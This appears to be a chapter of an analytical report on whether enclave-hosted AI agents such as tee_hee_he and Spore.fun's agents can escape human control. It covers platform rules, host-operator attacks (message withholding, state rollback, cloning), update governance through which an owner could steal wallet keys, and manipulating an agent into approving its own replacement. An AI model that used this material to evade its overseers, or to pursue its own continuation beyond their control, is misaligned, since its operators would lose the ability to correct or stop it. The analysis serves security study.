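X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automated posts for entertainment, information or novelty. A bot that just posts every 30 minutes could comply. The rules also tell users that they are "ultimately responsible" for whatever happens through their accounts. Neither these rules nor the *Developer Guidelines* mention transferring an account to a program, and both assume that a person or company answers for each one. Several of their requirements are awkward for an agent that has locked everyone out:

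- Automation must go through the API. The *Automation rules* warn that scripting the website may lead to permanent suspension, and the *Developer Guidelines* say that it does. tee_hee_he's lock-out scripted X's settings pages, so an agent launched the same way today would break the rules before its first post.

- The profile must name an operator. An automated account needs an "Automated" label, a line in its bio about who runs it, and a link to an account that a human manages. The link is for contact and accountability, so it needn't let the human post. But a bio that names an operator sits badly with the claim that the agent has none.

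- Bots that use AI to write replies need X's written approval in advance. An agent like the original one at Spore.fun, which mostly wrote replies, would depend on that approval for nearly everything it did.

- Developers must delete stored X content within 24 hours if X or the user concerned asks. If an agent stores other people's posts in its enclave, as Spore.fun's agents do, its own code would have to receive such requests and act on them.

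- X may audit a developer once a year, and the developer must provide reasonable access and documentation. Makers can show X the published code, but they can't open a locked enclave to show what the agent has stored.

An author who reads X's rules before launch can write a program that follows most of them. Later rule changes are a harder problem, because X can make them at any time and an agent whose code nobody can update keeps following the old rules.

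X also enforces its rules on a large scale. It told British members of parliament that it had suspended more than 800 million accounts in one year for manipulation (de Wolfe, *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts*). In July 2026 it removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, objected to AI that engages with users "without a human in the loop". The purge was aimed at automated replies in general, not at crypto agents, but the makers of enclave agents advertise this same absence of a human.

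### Eliza Labs against X

On 27 August 2025 Eliza Labs, which makes the agent-building framework ElizaOS, and its founder, Shaw Walters, sued X Corp. in a federal court in San Francisco. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions*, they alleged that X had obtained technical information from them, suspended both of their accounts without warning or legitimate reason, and launched copycat products. They also alleged that X had demanded they buy an enterprise license for $50,000 a month. No court tested these allegations.

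Within days, ElizaOS (2025) announced a "major victory" in its weekly update, saying X had restored the accounts. This is ElizaOS's own account of the dispute, and the lawsuit continued. In October the California court transferred the case to Texas because Eliza Labs had agreed to a forum selection clause, a contract term that sets where the parties must sue, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025). In November the plaintiffs filed a new version of the complaint that also named xAI, Musk's AI company, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs filed second amended US antitrust complaint against X Corp., xAI* (2025).

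The two sides then agreed to end the case, as MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025) reported on 23 December. The Texas court dismissed the claims with prejudice, so Eliza Labs cannot bring them again, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025). No judge decided whether X was entitled to suspend the accounts.

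The suspended accounts belonged to a company and a man, so the case doesn't show how X would treat an agent in an enclave. An agent would probably be in a weaker position. Eliza Labs could hire lawyers, and if its update is accurate, it had its accounts back within days of suing. A program is not a legal person, so it would need a human to sue on its behalf. If its makers sued, they would have to explain to the court why they could still recover an account they had publicly given away.

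### Signing every post

Nous Research suggests that an agent sign its posts with its wallet's key, so that readers can disregard any posts a hijacker adds to the account. The agent's developer can add signing without X's cooperation. Nous Research does not say that tee_hee_he signed its posts.

The agent should sign the date and the identifier of the post it is answering along with its text, so that a hijacker can't reuse the signature elsewhere. Suppose someone asks whether the agent supports a certain charity, and it signs only the text "Yes, I endorse it". A hijacker could later post the same reply and signature under a question about a memecoin, and the signature would verify because the words are the same.

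Numbering posts in sequence helps readers detect deletions. If they find posts 41 and 43 but not 42, they know that one is missing, though not what it contained. If X removes the most recent posts, readers can't tell until a later one appears.

An Ethereum signature also takes up nearly half of a 280-character post, because its 65 bytes become 130 characters in hexadecimal. The agent could publish its signatures on a separate page instead, but readers would have to look there.

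Most followers probably wouldn't check an agent's signature on a post. Truth Terminal's followers sold GOAT over a single misspelled word, so a false announcement from a familiar account could move a coin's price long before anyone checked. Signing posts also doesn't prevent a suspension. A suspended agent could publish signed messages elsewhere, but its followers would have to find them. Even while the account is open, X decides which replies reach the agent and could withhold some or invent others, so a signature doesn't show that the agent was answering real people.

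### Attested login systems

Nous Research's other proposal does need the platform's help. Nous argues that autonomous agents could easily use platforms such as Twitter, TikTok or Stripe if those companies ran part of their login systems in enclaves that outsiders could check by remote attestation. It adds that many large technology companies already use enclaves this way for compliance and privacy, but gives no examples.

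X would have to publish the code that checks passwords and handles resets. The agent's program could then request an attestation quote from X's login system, just as followers request one from the agent. If the code let a user switch off recovery permanently, and gave staff no way to switch it back on, neither a support employee nor Cock.li could get into the account. But X could no longer help that user after a theft or a lost password.

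An attested login system would control who can log in, but X could change an account without logging in. Posts are stored in other databases, and an employee with access to them could delete a post or add one under the agent's name. To prevent this, X would have to extend the enclave's protection to the system that stores and displays posts. X could also replace the login code with a new version. An agent that kept checking the attestation quote would notice the change, but by then it could do little except warn its followers, and it would depend on X to deliver the warning.

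Even if X did all this, it could still suspend an agent's account. X has good reason to keep that power, because a platform needs it to stop accounts from sending spam and to obey court orders to close them.

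## What the host operator can still do

X can silence an agent by suspending its account, and whoever runs the agent's machine can do so by switching it off. Condition 5 requires that the host operator can neither halt the agent nor override it. Nous Research admitted that tee_hee_he failed the halting part of this condition, since the makers could "pull the power plug" on its single machine. It also wrote that an administrator could influence the agent only by stopping its virtual machine entirely. That claim is too strong, because the agent still depended on the host for its disk, network connection and processor time.

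According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's enclave technology, a hostile hypervisor can pause and resume a protected virtual machine, take snapshots of it, move it elsewhere, and control the devices it uses. tee_hee_he ran on Intel's TDX, which differs in detail but leaves the host with much the same powers.

### Halting and starving

An enclave protects secrecy and integrity but not availability. Allen and colleagues count availability among the main strengths of blockchains. Asad and colleagues write that no design can enforce it against someone who controls the power switch, and that AMD's design doesn't try to. Because the exclusion is deliberate, a better chip of the same kind won't fix it. Any agent that runs on one machine therefore fails condition 5, however good its code is.

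The host operator can also leave the agent running but deprive it of processor time, memory or bandwidth. Suppose an agent has borrowed dollars against its ETH, under a smart contract that sells the ETH if its value falls below $15,000. The agent watches the price and adds collateral when necessary. If the host operator cuts the network for an hour while the price is falling, the agent can't add collateral and the contract sells the ETH. On many lending services, whoever triggers such a sale gets the collateral at a discount, and the host operator could be the one who triggers it. To outsiders, the interruption would look like a badly timed network failure.

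### Choosing which messages arrive

A more selective host operator can let most traffic through and block the rest. Encrypted connections stop him from reading messages or altering them unnoticed, but he can still see which server each connection goes to and drop the connection.

Suppose an agent sells its ETH if the price is below $2,000. It gets prices from three services and uses the median. They quote $1,988, $2,004 and $2,011, so the agent would keep its ETH. The host operator looks up the same public prices and blocks the connection to the third service. If the program continues with two replies, the median becomes $1,996, the average of $1,988 and $2,004, and the agent sells.

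Both prices the agent received were genuine, and the enclave ran the published code, so a fresh attestation quote would pass verification. Computational integrity, as Allen and colleagues use the term, ensures that an output came from running a certain program on a certain input. It doesn't ensure that the input was complete. By withholding messages, the host operator can choose among the decisions the program would make on incomplete information.

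How much power this gives him depends on what the program does when a reply is missing. If the agent requires all three replies, the host operator can prevent a sale by blocking any one of them, even in a price crash. A better rule is to sell only when at least two services quote less than $2,000. The operator can then never cause a sale by blocking replies, although he can still prevent one by blocking two. An author can write many rules so that missing replies lead to inaction, but inaction is sometimes the costly choice, as it was for the agent with the loan.

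Agents that read a blockchain have a similar problem, because an old block is as genuine as a new one. In *The Forking Way*, a study of 29 systems that combine enclaves with blockchains, Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) note that an enclave needs a connection to at least one honest blockchain node. The usual advice for lightweight Bitcoin programs is to connect to at least four. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* recommends several independent data providers in case one supplies false data. But all these connections pass through the host operator, who can hold back everything after a certain block. The agent might notice that no new block has arrived for hours, unless the host also controls its clock.

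### Restarting from an old state

To survive a restart, an agent has to save its state in encrypted files that the host operator can't read or change. But the operator can keep old copies and give the agent one of them when it restarts. The agent can tell from the encryption that it wrote the file, but not that the file is the latest version. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on recovering enclave systems after crashes, notes that enclaves still don't guarantee that a program resumes after an interruption in the same state it was in before, a property called state continuity.

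The grants agent might save its state on Monday evening, pay applicant B 0.1 ETH on Tuesday, and save again. The host operator could then cut the power and restart the agent with Monday's file. The agent would have no record of the grant, so if B applied again, it might well pay him again. A daily spending limit fails in the same way if the agent keeps the running total in its own files. With a limit of $50, a host operator who restarts the agent twenty times in a day could get it to spend $1,000.

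AMD's hardware detects when a hypervisor puts old data back into a running machine's memory, according to Asad and colleagues, but this protection doesn't cover the disk. An agent that saves nothing has no old state to restore, but it would lose its memory and its wallet key at every restart.

### Running two copies from one state

The host operator can also start a second copy of the agent from the same saved state. Wilde and colleagues point out that enclaves provide no way to tell apart two copies of the same program on the same machine. Both copies can open the saved files, so both have the wallet's key, and both can produce valid quotes.

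If the two copies of the grants agent choose different artists, the host operator can let out the payment he prefers and block the other. Nothing would look odd on the network, because every payment from an Ethereum account carries a sequence number, both copies would use the same one, and only one payment would arrive. The host operator would have the same choice between drafts that an operator like Ayrey had, even though he never sees the key.

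Wilde and colleagues found a working attack of this kind on an older Phala platform that used Intel's SGX. An attacker could run two instances of a program with the same code and address, and choose which of them answered each request. The person asking could not tell whether the answer came from an instance with outdated information. The researchers reported the problem to Phala. Their finding doesn't show that dstack on TDX has the same flaw, but dstack's design does allow several copies of a program. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* describes a separate key management service that supplies secrets to approved programs and gives the same signing key to all machines running one application. The application's author can restrict which machines qualify.

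### Counters and blockchain checkpoints

A monotonic counter is a number stored in hardware that can only go up. The agent raises the counter each time it saves its state and stores the new value in the file. If the counter stands at 58 and the file contains 57, the agent detects that the file is old and does not start.

Wilde and colleagues report that most platforms no longer support such counters. Intel once offered them for SGX, but *CRISP* (2024) calls them impractical because of their performance and limits on their use. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) stresses that counters also don't stop the host from running copies. It says a full defence needs a trusted third party, which can be one service or a group of machines. Phala leaves it to developers to add counters to dstack applications. They would have to keep the last known value somewhere the host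 operator can't reset, since the host could roll back a counter on the agent's own disk along with everything else.

A blockchain can be that third party. Before each action, the agent sends a smart contract the hashes of its new state and the previous one. The contract accepts only one successor to each state. If the host operator restarts the agent from state 57, or runs a second copy from it, the contract rejects another state 58. For payments, the wallet can itself be a smart contract that records the new state and sends the money in a single transaction, so one can't happen without the other. Before posting on X, the agent has to wait until it sees that the blockchain has accepted the new state.

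Each checkpoint requires a fee and takes time. Wilde and colleagues give an average of 12 seconds between blocks on Ethereum and 10 minutes on Bitcoin, and the newest blocks are sometimes not final. An agent that posts every 30 minutes needs only 48 checkpoints a day, but one that trades several times a second couldn't wait for a checkpoint at each trade.

Even then, the host operator can hold back a checkpoint, restart the agent from the last accepted state and rerun the model until it gives a decision the operator likes. Wilde and colleagues suggest that each copy generate a fresh signing key when it starts, and that users agree in advance which key counts. This prevents the operator from choosing among copies, but a crash then ends the agent's identity, and someone has to approve the new key.

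### Replicas with several hosts

None of these measures keeps an agent running. It needs replicas for that, which are copies that its author deliberately runs with several host operators. Suppose each host has a 5 per cent chance of permanently shutting down its machine in a given year, and the agent stops only if all of them do. With three independent hosts, the chance that the agent stops that year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

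| Machines | Independent hosts | Independent hosts that share a 1% risk | One company runs them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 5% |

If one company runs every machine and decides to drop the agent, it will presumably drop all the replicas together, so adding machines does not reduce that risk. Replicas run by separate companies can also fail together, as the third column shows, because the companies may be subject to the same court or run the same faulty software. If there is a 1 per cent chance that such a common cause stops them all, the risk stays at 1 per cent or higher however many replicas there are. Networks that anyone may join can have this weakness too. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an open network whose machines are all in Google's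 American data centers.

Replicas also have to agree on what to do, or five of them will write five different posts. CCF, the Microsoft framework, runs a voting protocol inside the enclaves. One machine leads, and a decision counts only after most of the others have recorded it. But if a host restarts a machine from an old state, that machine may vote twice on the same question. *Chimera* addresses this problem.

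Running full copies of the agent on more hosts improves availability but makes the key less secure, because each host is another place where it could leak. If each host has a 1 per cent chance of extracting the key, the chance that at least one of five does is 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). The usual remedy is to split the key into shares so that, for example, any three of five machines can sign together. The chance that hosts steal enough shares then falls to about 0.001 per cent, but the chance of a halt rises to 0.12 per cent, because the agent can't sign once three machines are gone. Splitting the key also makes signing slower, and it doesn't work for an X password, because X's login page requires the whole password.

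### Physical access

These calculations assume that a chip can keep secrets from the person who owns it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how researchers with physical access to the machines extracted the signing keys behind the forged TDX quote of October 2025, and did the same for SGX a month earlier. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks out of scope. As a result, Asad and colleagues explain, a customer distrusts the hosting company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it not to tamper with the hardware. That trust is reasonable for a hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company, but it is a poor basis for an independence claim when the agent's makers hold the machine, because they are the people the enclave has to keep out. The 2025 results undermine Phala's claim that even hackers with physical access couldn't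 tamper with tee_hee_he. The MEV Letter objects that researchers attacked a lab copy of Flashbots' BuilderNet, which doesn't represent the production system. That may well be right for machines in a guarded data center, but it offers little reassurance about a server in a developer's office.

### Rented machines and approved hosts

An agent could also rent machines from a decentralised network and move whenever a host stops running it. Files sealed to one chip can't be opened on another machine, so Phala designed dstack's key management service to let any approved machine open the agent's files. The agent then depends on that service as well as on its host. Another person or program also has to detect the halt and start the replacement, because a halted agent can't.

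Physical attacks make it risky to rent machines from strangers. Researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged quote and received its shared secret, and they advised such networks to restrict who can join. Phala now ties each of its cloud servers to a hardware identity and lets outsiders check that their programs run only on approved processors in verified data centers. This protects secrets better, but whoever maintains the list of approved machines can remove one. A single party may therefore still be able to shut out an agent that moves freely among approved hosts.

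### Who ran the machines

There is little evidence about who hosted tee_hee_he, but it points to people close to the project. Nous Research wrote that "we" could unplug the machine, without naming its owner. Phala mentions a copy of the operating system image taken from "our server", which may mean that Phala hosted the agent. Whichever of them was the host, one party could have stopped tee_hee_he, and it ran on a single machine, so condition 5 failed.

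Coinbase's signing enclaves use Nitro, and only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, so Amazon is their host. Nobody appears to have published who owned the machines behind Spore.fun's agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers had locked themselves out or were also the hosts.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that an attestation quote contains no evidence of where the machine is. An agent may also have more than one host operator. A developer who rents a whole server runs its operating system and hypervisor, while the data center owns the hardware, and either can switch it off. Flashbots and Intel have each proposed that hosting companies sign a statement that a given machine belongs to them. An agent's followers would then know which company could halt it, and could check whether its replicas had different hosts.

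## Code updates and key recovery

A host operator can stop an agent or restart it from an old state, but he can't give it a different program without changing its measurement. Someone who can get a new measurement approved can replace the program openly. Condition 6 requires that no one can later change an agent's code or extract its keys. A short argument suggests that no agent can meet it for long and stay in working order:

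1. If an agent's code can change, whoever approves the changes controls the agent.
2. If its code cannot change, the agent decays. It keeps its bugs, loses contact with services that change, and may fail attestation once its machine's firmware is out of date.
3. An agent's code either can change or cannot.

So either someone keeps control of the agent or it decays. The third premise must be true, but the first two are less absolute than they seem.

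### How an agent with fixed code decays

Bugs are the best evidence for the second premise. The blockchain project NEAR publishes Shade Agents, a framework for enclave agents whose money is held in a smart contract. In *Shade Agent Framework 2.0*, Hassall (2026) announced on 23 February that the previous version had "known critical vulnerabilities" and urged developers to upgrade as soon as possible. The announcement doesn't describe the flaws. An agent with code that couldn't be changed would have had to keep running the old version, with its money exposed to anyone who found the flaws.

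Less than two months later, NEAR deprecated the framework. According to NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)*, active maintenance ended after 19 April 2026, and teams still using the code have to write their own fixes. An agent whose code can be updated can therefore still decay if nobody writes the updates.

Changes to outside services can also break an agent. One agent lost access to its email when Cock.li closed the webmail it used, and an agent that requests one particular language model stops working when the provider retires that model.

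Firmware is a weaker reason, because the host operator can usually update it without touching the agent's code. Fixed code becomes a problem only if the host neglects the updates or the chip maker stops issuing them. The agent then has to move to another machine and may lose its keys in the process.

How long an agent can run without updates depends on how much it relies on outside services. A program that only signs payments from its own wallet might run unchanged for years, while one that uses X through a browser might break within months. An agent meant to run for a week hardly needs updates. Nous Research and Teleport described no way to update tee_hee_he before its timed release, so they accepted fixed code for seven days and human control after that. A deployer can also leave a running agent unchanged and fix only its successors, as Spore.fun's developers did between generations.

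### What a key depends on

If an agent seals its wallet key to one chip, the key is lost when the machine breaks. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) points out that the chip secret protecting sealed files on Intel's SGX can't be replaced, so a machine that has leaked it stays vulnerable even after a patch.

A key management service avoids this by generating keys on separate machines and sending them to any enclave that passes its checks. For condition 6, the important design choice is what the service derives the keys from.

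| The key depends on | After the machine breaks | After a code update |
|---|---|---|
| One chip and one program | Lost | Lost |
| The program's measurement | Available on another machine | Unavailable to the new program |
| The application's ID | Available on another machine | Available to the new program, if approved |

The second design would let an agent change machines without letting anyone change its program and keep the wallet. The dstack system follows the third design, although Zhou and colleagues write that it derives an application's secret from "its code and configurations", which sounds like the second. According to zkSecurity, an application's ID in dstack stays the same after an update. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* explains that the service releases keys to any program on the approved list for that ID. The keys include one for signing and one for decrypting the disk,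 so a new program inherits whatever the old one had.

The service must also survive broken machines. Zhou and colleagues describe two versions. In one, every machine has a full copy of the root key, from which it derives all other keys. The root key can be recovered as long as one machine survives, but an attacker who compromises any machine can obtain it. In the other, each machine has only a share of the root key.

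### Taking the wallet with an approved update

In the blockchain-based version of dstack's service, each application has a smart contract that stores a list of approved programs and a list of approved machines. The contract's owner can edit both. The owner is initially the account that created the contract, normally the deployer's. Phala writes that its own servers can read the lists but not change them. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* points out that without such a contract, the hosting provider's servers decide which machines get keys.

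A dishonest owner could take an agent's money as follows:

1. He writes a program that sends him the wallet's key. Its compose hash is, say, 5d20.

2. He signs a transaction that adds 5d20 to the approved programs.

3. He restarts the agent's virtual machine with the new program.

4. The processor signs a quote containing 5d20. The quote is genuine, because the program really is running in an enclave.

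5. The key service verifies the quote, finds the program and the machine on the lists, and releases the keys.

6. The program sends him the wallet's key, and he empties the wallet. Removing 5d20 from the list afterwards doesn't help, since, as Algithami stresses, blockchain payments can't be reversed.

The owner doesn't break the enclave or see any key before the last step. The second step leaves a public record, but only of the program's hash.

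The owner could also add a server in his own office to the list of approved machines, start the agent's unchanged program there, and extract the keys with a physical attack on the chip.

### Lists that belong to someone else

People other than the application's owner also approve code. Lit Protocol runs a service called Chipotle on dstack. Chipotle isn't an AI agent, but its documentation describes the controls in unusual detail. According to Lit's *Upgrade Governance*, two of four signers must approve each new program, and someone must then deploy it in a separate step. Lit concludes that "no single party at all" can push code to the enclave on its own.

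That conclusion seems too strong. Phala owns the shared contract that approves operating system images and the key service's own code, and two of three Phala signers must approve any change to it. In dstack the operating system measures the application, so a malicious image could report one of Lit's approved hashes while running something else, and the key service would presumably release Lit's keys to it. A malicious version of the key service could copy the root key, at least where each machine holds all of it. Either attack would leave a transaction on Phala's contract but none on Lit's, so someone who audits only Lit's contract would miss it. There is no sign that Phala has done either.

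### Shade Agents

NEAR's framework recovers from hardware failure without saving the agent's key. NEAR's *Terminology* explains that the agent generates a new key every time it starts, so the money has to belong to a smart contract, called the agent contract, instead of to the agent. The process has four steps:

1. The agent creates a key and puts the name of the matching account in the report data of a quote.

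2. It sends the quote to the agent contract, which checks the measurements and the machine's hardware ID against approved lists, then registers the agent for a limited time.

3. When the agent wants to pay someone, it calls the contract, which checks that the registration is still valid.

4. The contract asks Chain Signatures, NEAR's signing service, to sign the payment.

If the machine is destroyed, someone starts the same program on another approved machine and registers it. The old key is lost, but it only gave the right to call the contract. NEAR's *Security Considerations* warns developers not to store these keys anywhere, because an unapproved program might then use a key that the contract still accepts.

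The contract's owner approves the measurements. In the usual update, according to NEAR's *Agent Contract*, the owner approves the new program, gives the people who run the agents perhaps a week to switch, and then removes the old one. Both programs can use the money during that week. By default, anyone with an approved machine can start an approved program and register it, so the owner can bring in new code without the current host's help.

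The contract can also limit what any agent does, for example by allowing at most 0.1 ETH a day. NEAR recommends such limits in case someone breaks the enclave and extracts a key. These limits partly answer the first premise, because a person who can replace only the agent's program could not take more than the limit. But in NEAR's reference version the owner can also replace the contract's code and remove the limit. A deployer who wants the limit to bind the owner has to make the contract unchangeable and delete any access keys left over from setting up its account, since anyone who has such a key can withdraw the money directly.

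NEAR's *Shade Agents* calls these "the first truly autonomous AI agents" but also explains that a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote through smart contracts, can manage the approved code. Such an agent may pay and trade without asking anyone, but the DAO's members can vote to replace it.

### Who approves an update

The developer who described update rules to Hu and colleagues listed "single key, multisig, or on-chain DAO rules". A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of people have signed. Another interviewee imagined a group that could co-sign an agent's upgrade or freeze the agent. The table compares these arrangements with three others, assuming that the approved list is on a blockchain and that no separate limit protects the wallet.

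| Who must approve | Who could take the wallet | How fast | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator | That person, or a thief with his key | Minutes | A new hash, as it takes effect |
| Several signers | Enough of them acting together | Minutes to hours | The new hash and who signed |
| Token holders | Anyone with enough votes | Usually the length of the vote | The proposal and the votes |
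| Any of these, plus a waiting period | The same people | Only after the wait | The new hash, before it takes effect |
| The agent itself | Whoever can make it agree | Minutes | The agent's signature |
| Nobody, because the code is fixed | Nobody by an update; possibly someone who finds a bug | As fast as the bug allows | Perhaps only the missing money |

A multisig protects against a thief or a single dishonest employee, but not against a company whose own people hold enough of the keys. For production use, Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organizations, a threshold of at least two thirds, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Lit's arrangement has fewer signers (four), a lower threshold (two of the four), and no delay. Lit acknowledges the missing delay and suggests that customers who need one run their own copy.

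An attacker may be able to buy control of a token-holder vote. If an agent's wallet contains $3 million, its crypto tokens are worth $20 million in total, and holders of a tenth of the tokens usually vote, then slightly more than $2 million buys enough tokens to outvote them. The buyer can then approve a program that takes the $3 million. Large purchases would raise the token's price, and the threat might bring out more voters, so the attack might be unprofitable. But the wallet is safe only while a majority of the votes costs more than the wallet is worth, and that can change quickly because a memecoin can lose most of its value in a day.

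A deployer could also require the agent's consent to updates, which seems closer to independence. The owner of a dstack application can be another smart contract, so the deployer could write one that adds a program only if the agent's own key has signed the request. The agent would use its language model to decide whether to sign. Anyone who can dictate the model's output could then get a replacement program approved, and so could anyone who finds a persuasive message, as Freysa's winner did. A broken agent could also refuse a repair it needs or crash before responding. It works better to require the agent's approval in addition to that of several human signers, although an agent that can veto every update may block the fix for a dangerous bug.

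A deployer could easily make an agent's code permanent in dstack by transferring the application's contract to an address that can't sign. Phala's *Multisig Governance* warns that an owner who does this loses the ability to update the application forever. The transfer would also freeze the list of approved machines. If those machines all failed, the key service would still have the agent's keys but could not release them. The deployer could avoid this by allowing any machine before the transfer, but then a stranger could run the agent on a server at home and attack the chip. Phala would also still control the lists in the shared contract.

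### A depositor who needs three days

A waiting period before a code update is meant to let users withdraw if they are "uncomfortable with the incoming code hash", according to NEAR's *Key Components*. It doesn't change who can take control of the wallet. Whether users have time to withdraw depends on how long the waiting period lasts and how long a withdrawal takes.

Suppose a trading agent holds many people's deposits, and each code update can take effect only 48 hours after approval. Withdrawals take 24 hours because the agent has to sell investments first. One depositor checks the list of approved updates every evening at eight.

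- Monday, 09:00: The owner queues a new program.
- Monday, 20:00: The depositor sees the new hash and asks a programmer she trusts to read the source.
- Tuesday, 20:00: The programmer finds a function that can send deposits anywhere. She requests her money.
- Wednesday, 09:00: The wait ends, and the new program gets the keys.
- Wednesday, 20:00: Her money would have arrived.

She is 11 hours too late. With a wait of 72 hours, the new program would start on Thursday at 09:00, 13 hours after her withdrawal finished. In general, the wait must be at least the sum of the longest gap between checks, the time needed to review the code and the time needed to withdraw. For her that is 24 + 24 + 24 = 72 hours, the top of Phala's recommended range.

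She could save a day by withdrawing first and reading the code afterwards. If every depositor did that, each update would start a run on the agent, and it might not be able to sell its investments in 24 hours.

People must also be able to withdraw their deposits without the agent's involvement. If the agent has to process each request, the host operator can block withdrawals before a code update by switching the agent off and restarting it with the new program. A smart contract that holds the deposits and lets people withdraw directly would remove this risk, but only for money that the agent hasn't already lent or invested elsewhere.

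The delay also applies to urgent repairs. Phala writes that its proposed waiting period can't be skipped, even to remove a compromised program from the list. An honest owner who fixes a serious bug must therefore decide whether to publish the repaired source during the wait. Depositors need it to judge the new program, but an attacker can compare it with the old source, find the bug and exploit it before the repair takes effect.

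The owner could delay only additions to the list and let removals take effect at once. This would let him cut off a dangerous program quickly, but it would also let him stop the agent without notice. Dstack's key service checks the list when a machine starts, so a removed program that is already running presumably keeps its keys until someone restarts it. A Shade agent loses access at its next protected call to the contract, because the contract repeats the check each time.

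A delay on additions also doesn't affect programs already on the list. Lit Protocol notes that old hashes stay approved until the signers remove them, so its staff can return to an earlier version without a new vote, which is useful when an update fails. But if an earlier version of an agent had a bug that leaked keys, its deployer could restart that version and exploit the bug without waiting. A careful depositor therefore has to read every program on the list.

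### Claims that survive an update path

An agent whose code can change fails condition 6, whoever approves the changes. The number of signers and the length of the wait determine how hard and how visible a takeover would be. Fixed code can meet the condition for a while, but if the keys come from a service like dstack's, that service's code and lists must be unchangeable too. dstack's shared contract doesn't meet this requirement as long as Phala's signers can edit it.

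Several narrower claims can still be true. For example, no single person can change the agent if every list requires several signers who don't answer to the same boss.

Observers can have strong evidence that only the approved programs could have used the keys so far. Each approval is a blockchain transaction, and Lit Protocol describes how to look up every addition and removal and see who signed it. An observer who reads all the programs approved since launch, and also checks the key service's history, can rule out a takeover by update up to that day, but can't predict the next approval.

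The claim "no unannounced human control" has further requirements. Every change that could give someone the keys must be announced publicly and delayed before it takes effect, including new machines, operating system images, key services and code for the contract itself. Outsiders must be able to obtain and read the source code for any pending change. The list of approved programs must not include an old version with a known vulnerability, and unmeasured settings must not let the deployer steer the agent. Even then, the claim covers only control through updates, because a model provider can change the agent's answers without announcing it.

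This claim may be almost as useful to a depositor as full independence, if she can withdraw her money in time. Followers on X have nothing to withdraw, but they would know when a different program might start writing the posts.

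## Agents that pay for their own hosting

An agent whose code nobody can change still stops if nobody pays its hosting bill, so condition 7 requires it to pay for its own upkeep. An enclave lets a program keep money that its deployer can't take back, but the program still has to get the money from someone.

### The life cycle at Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun, which Phala's founder Marvin Tong and his team launched on 25 December 2024. The day before, Tong (2024) promised agents that would survive and reproduce "completely free from human intervention" in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*. The second of the project's ten founding rules, as listed by the crypto writer 0xjs, requires an AI to create its own wealth and resources.

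Each agent was supposed to go through the same cycle:

1. The agent issues a crypto token on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. It also creates its own X login inside the enclave and starts promoting the coin.

2. Traders buy the coin. The agent rents its enclave from Phala with the money that this early trading brings in.

3. If the total value of the coin reaches $500,000, the agent reproduces. Its program creates a wallet for a new agent, issues a coin for it and gives it a copy of the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts.

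4. If the coin doesn't reach $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent deletes itself, and any money it has left goes into a common fund.

The threshold is based on the coin's price, not on how much money the agent has for rent. The original agent's coin has a supply of one billion, so a total value of $500,000 means a price of $0.0005 per coin. An agent that owned 5 per cent of the coins would have $25,000 on paper, but would get less if it sold them all, because a large sale lowers the price. Another agent might have a year's rent in its wallet and still have to delete itself because its coin was unpopular.

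### Thirteen offspring, none still running by May 2025

Hu and Rong studied the original agent's posts and Solana records of coin launches, prices and transactions. They also held two one-hour interviews with core developers. They thank Tong and a colleague at Phala for sharing data, so part of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the project.

The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, followed by three more generations of six, four and one agents. All 13 descendants had stopped running by 18 May 2025. The original agent was still running on that date, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and $114,072.45 in its wallet.

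Reaching the $500,000 threshold evidently did not keep an agent running for long. The six third-generation agents could exist only if Adam's or Eve's coin had passed it, yet neither Adam nor Eve was running in May. Hu and Rong don't explain why each agent stopped. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" at first that both coins attracted large sums almost immediately. Interest in memecoins then faded, and the agents had no other income.

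The new agents also had trouble with snipers, which are traders and bots that buy a coin the moment it appears. On Pump.fun the price rises with each purchase, so the first buyers pay the least and can sell to later ones at a profit. Snipers watched the public wallets that paid for launches. When a parent agent issued a coin for its offspring, the snipers bought up the initial supply in the same block of transactions as the launch. This left little for ordinary buyers, and the new agent had no working market for its coin. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1", by which they probably mean the first attempts to launch offspring, since the original agent survived.

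### Who changed the launch method

The launch method changed twice within about three months. The first patch divided the money among seven candidate coins and kept the one with the fewest snipers. This hurt legitimate buyers of the other six, who complained of a "pre-announced rug", meaning the issuer had planned to abandon coins people had paid for. The second patch issued candidates one at a time, abandoned any that attracted suspicious early buying, and published a coin's address only once the buyers looked genuine.

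The developers made these changes. Hu and Rong call the new launch routine a system-level evolutionary response in one passage, but elsewhere they describe the patches as developer interventions that were crucial to the survival of later generations. The second description is more accurate, because an offspring's random changes affected settings such as posting frequency and prompt style, and such changes could not have produced a new launch procedure.

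Tong also wrote the memo that gave the two lines of descent different financial rules. Adam's offspring would launch without protection against snipers. Eve's would accept suggestions from people, limit how much any one person could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of their money for operating costs and payments to the parent. The developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent.

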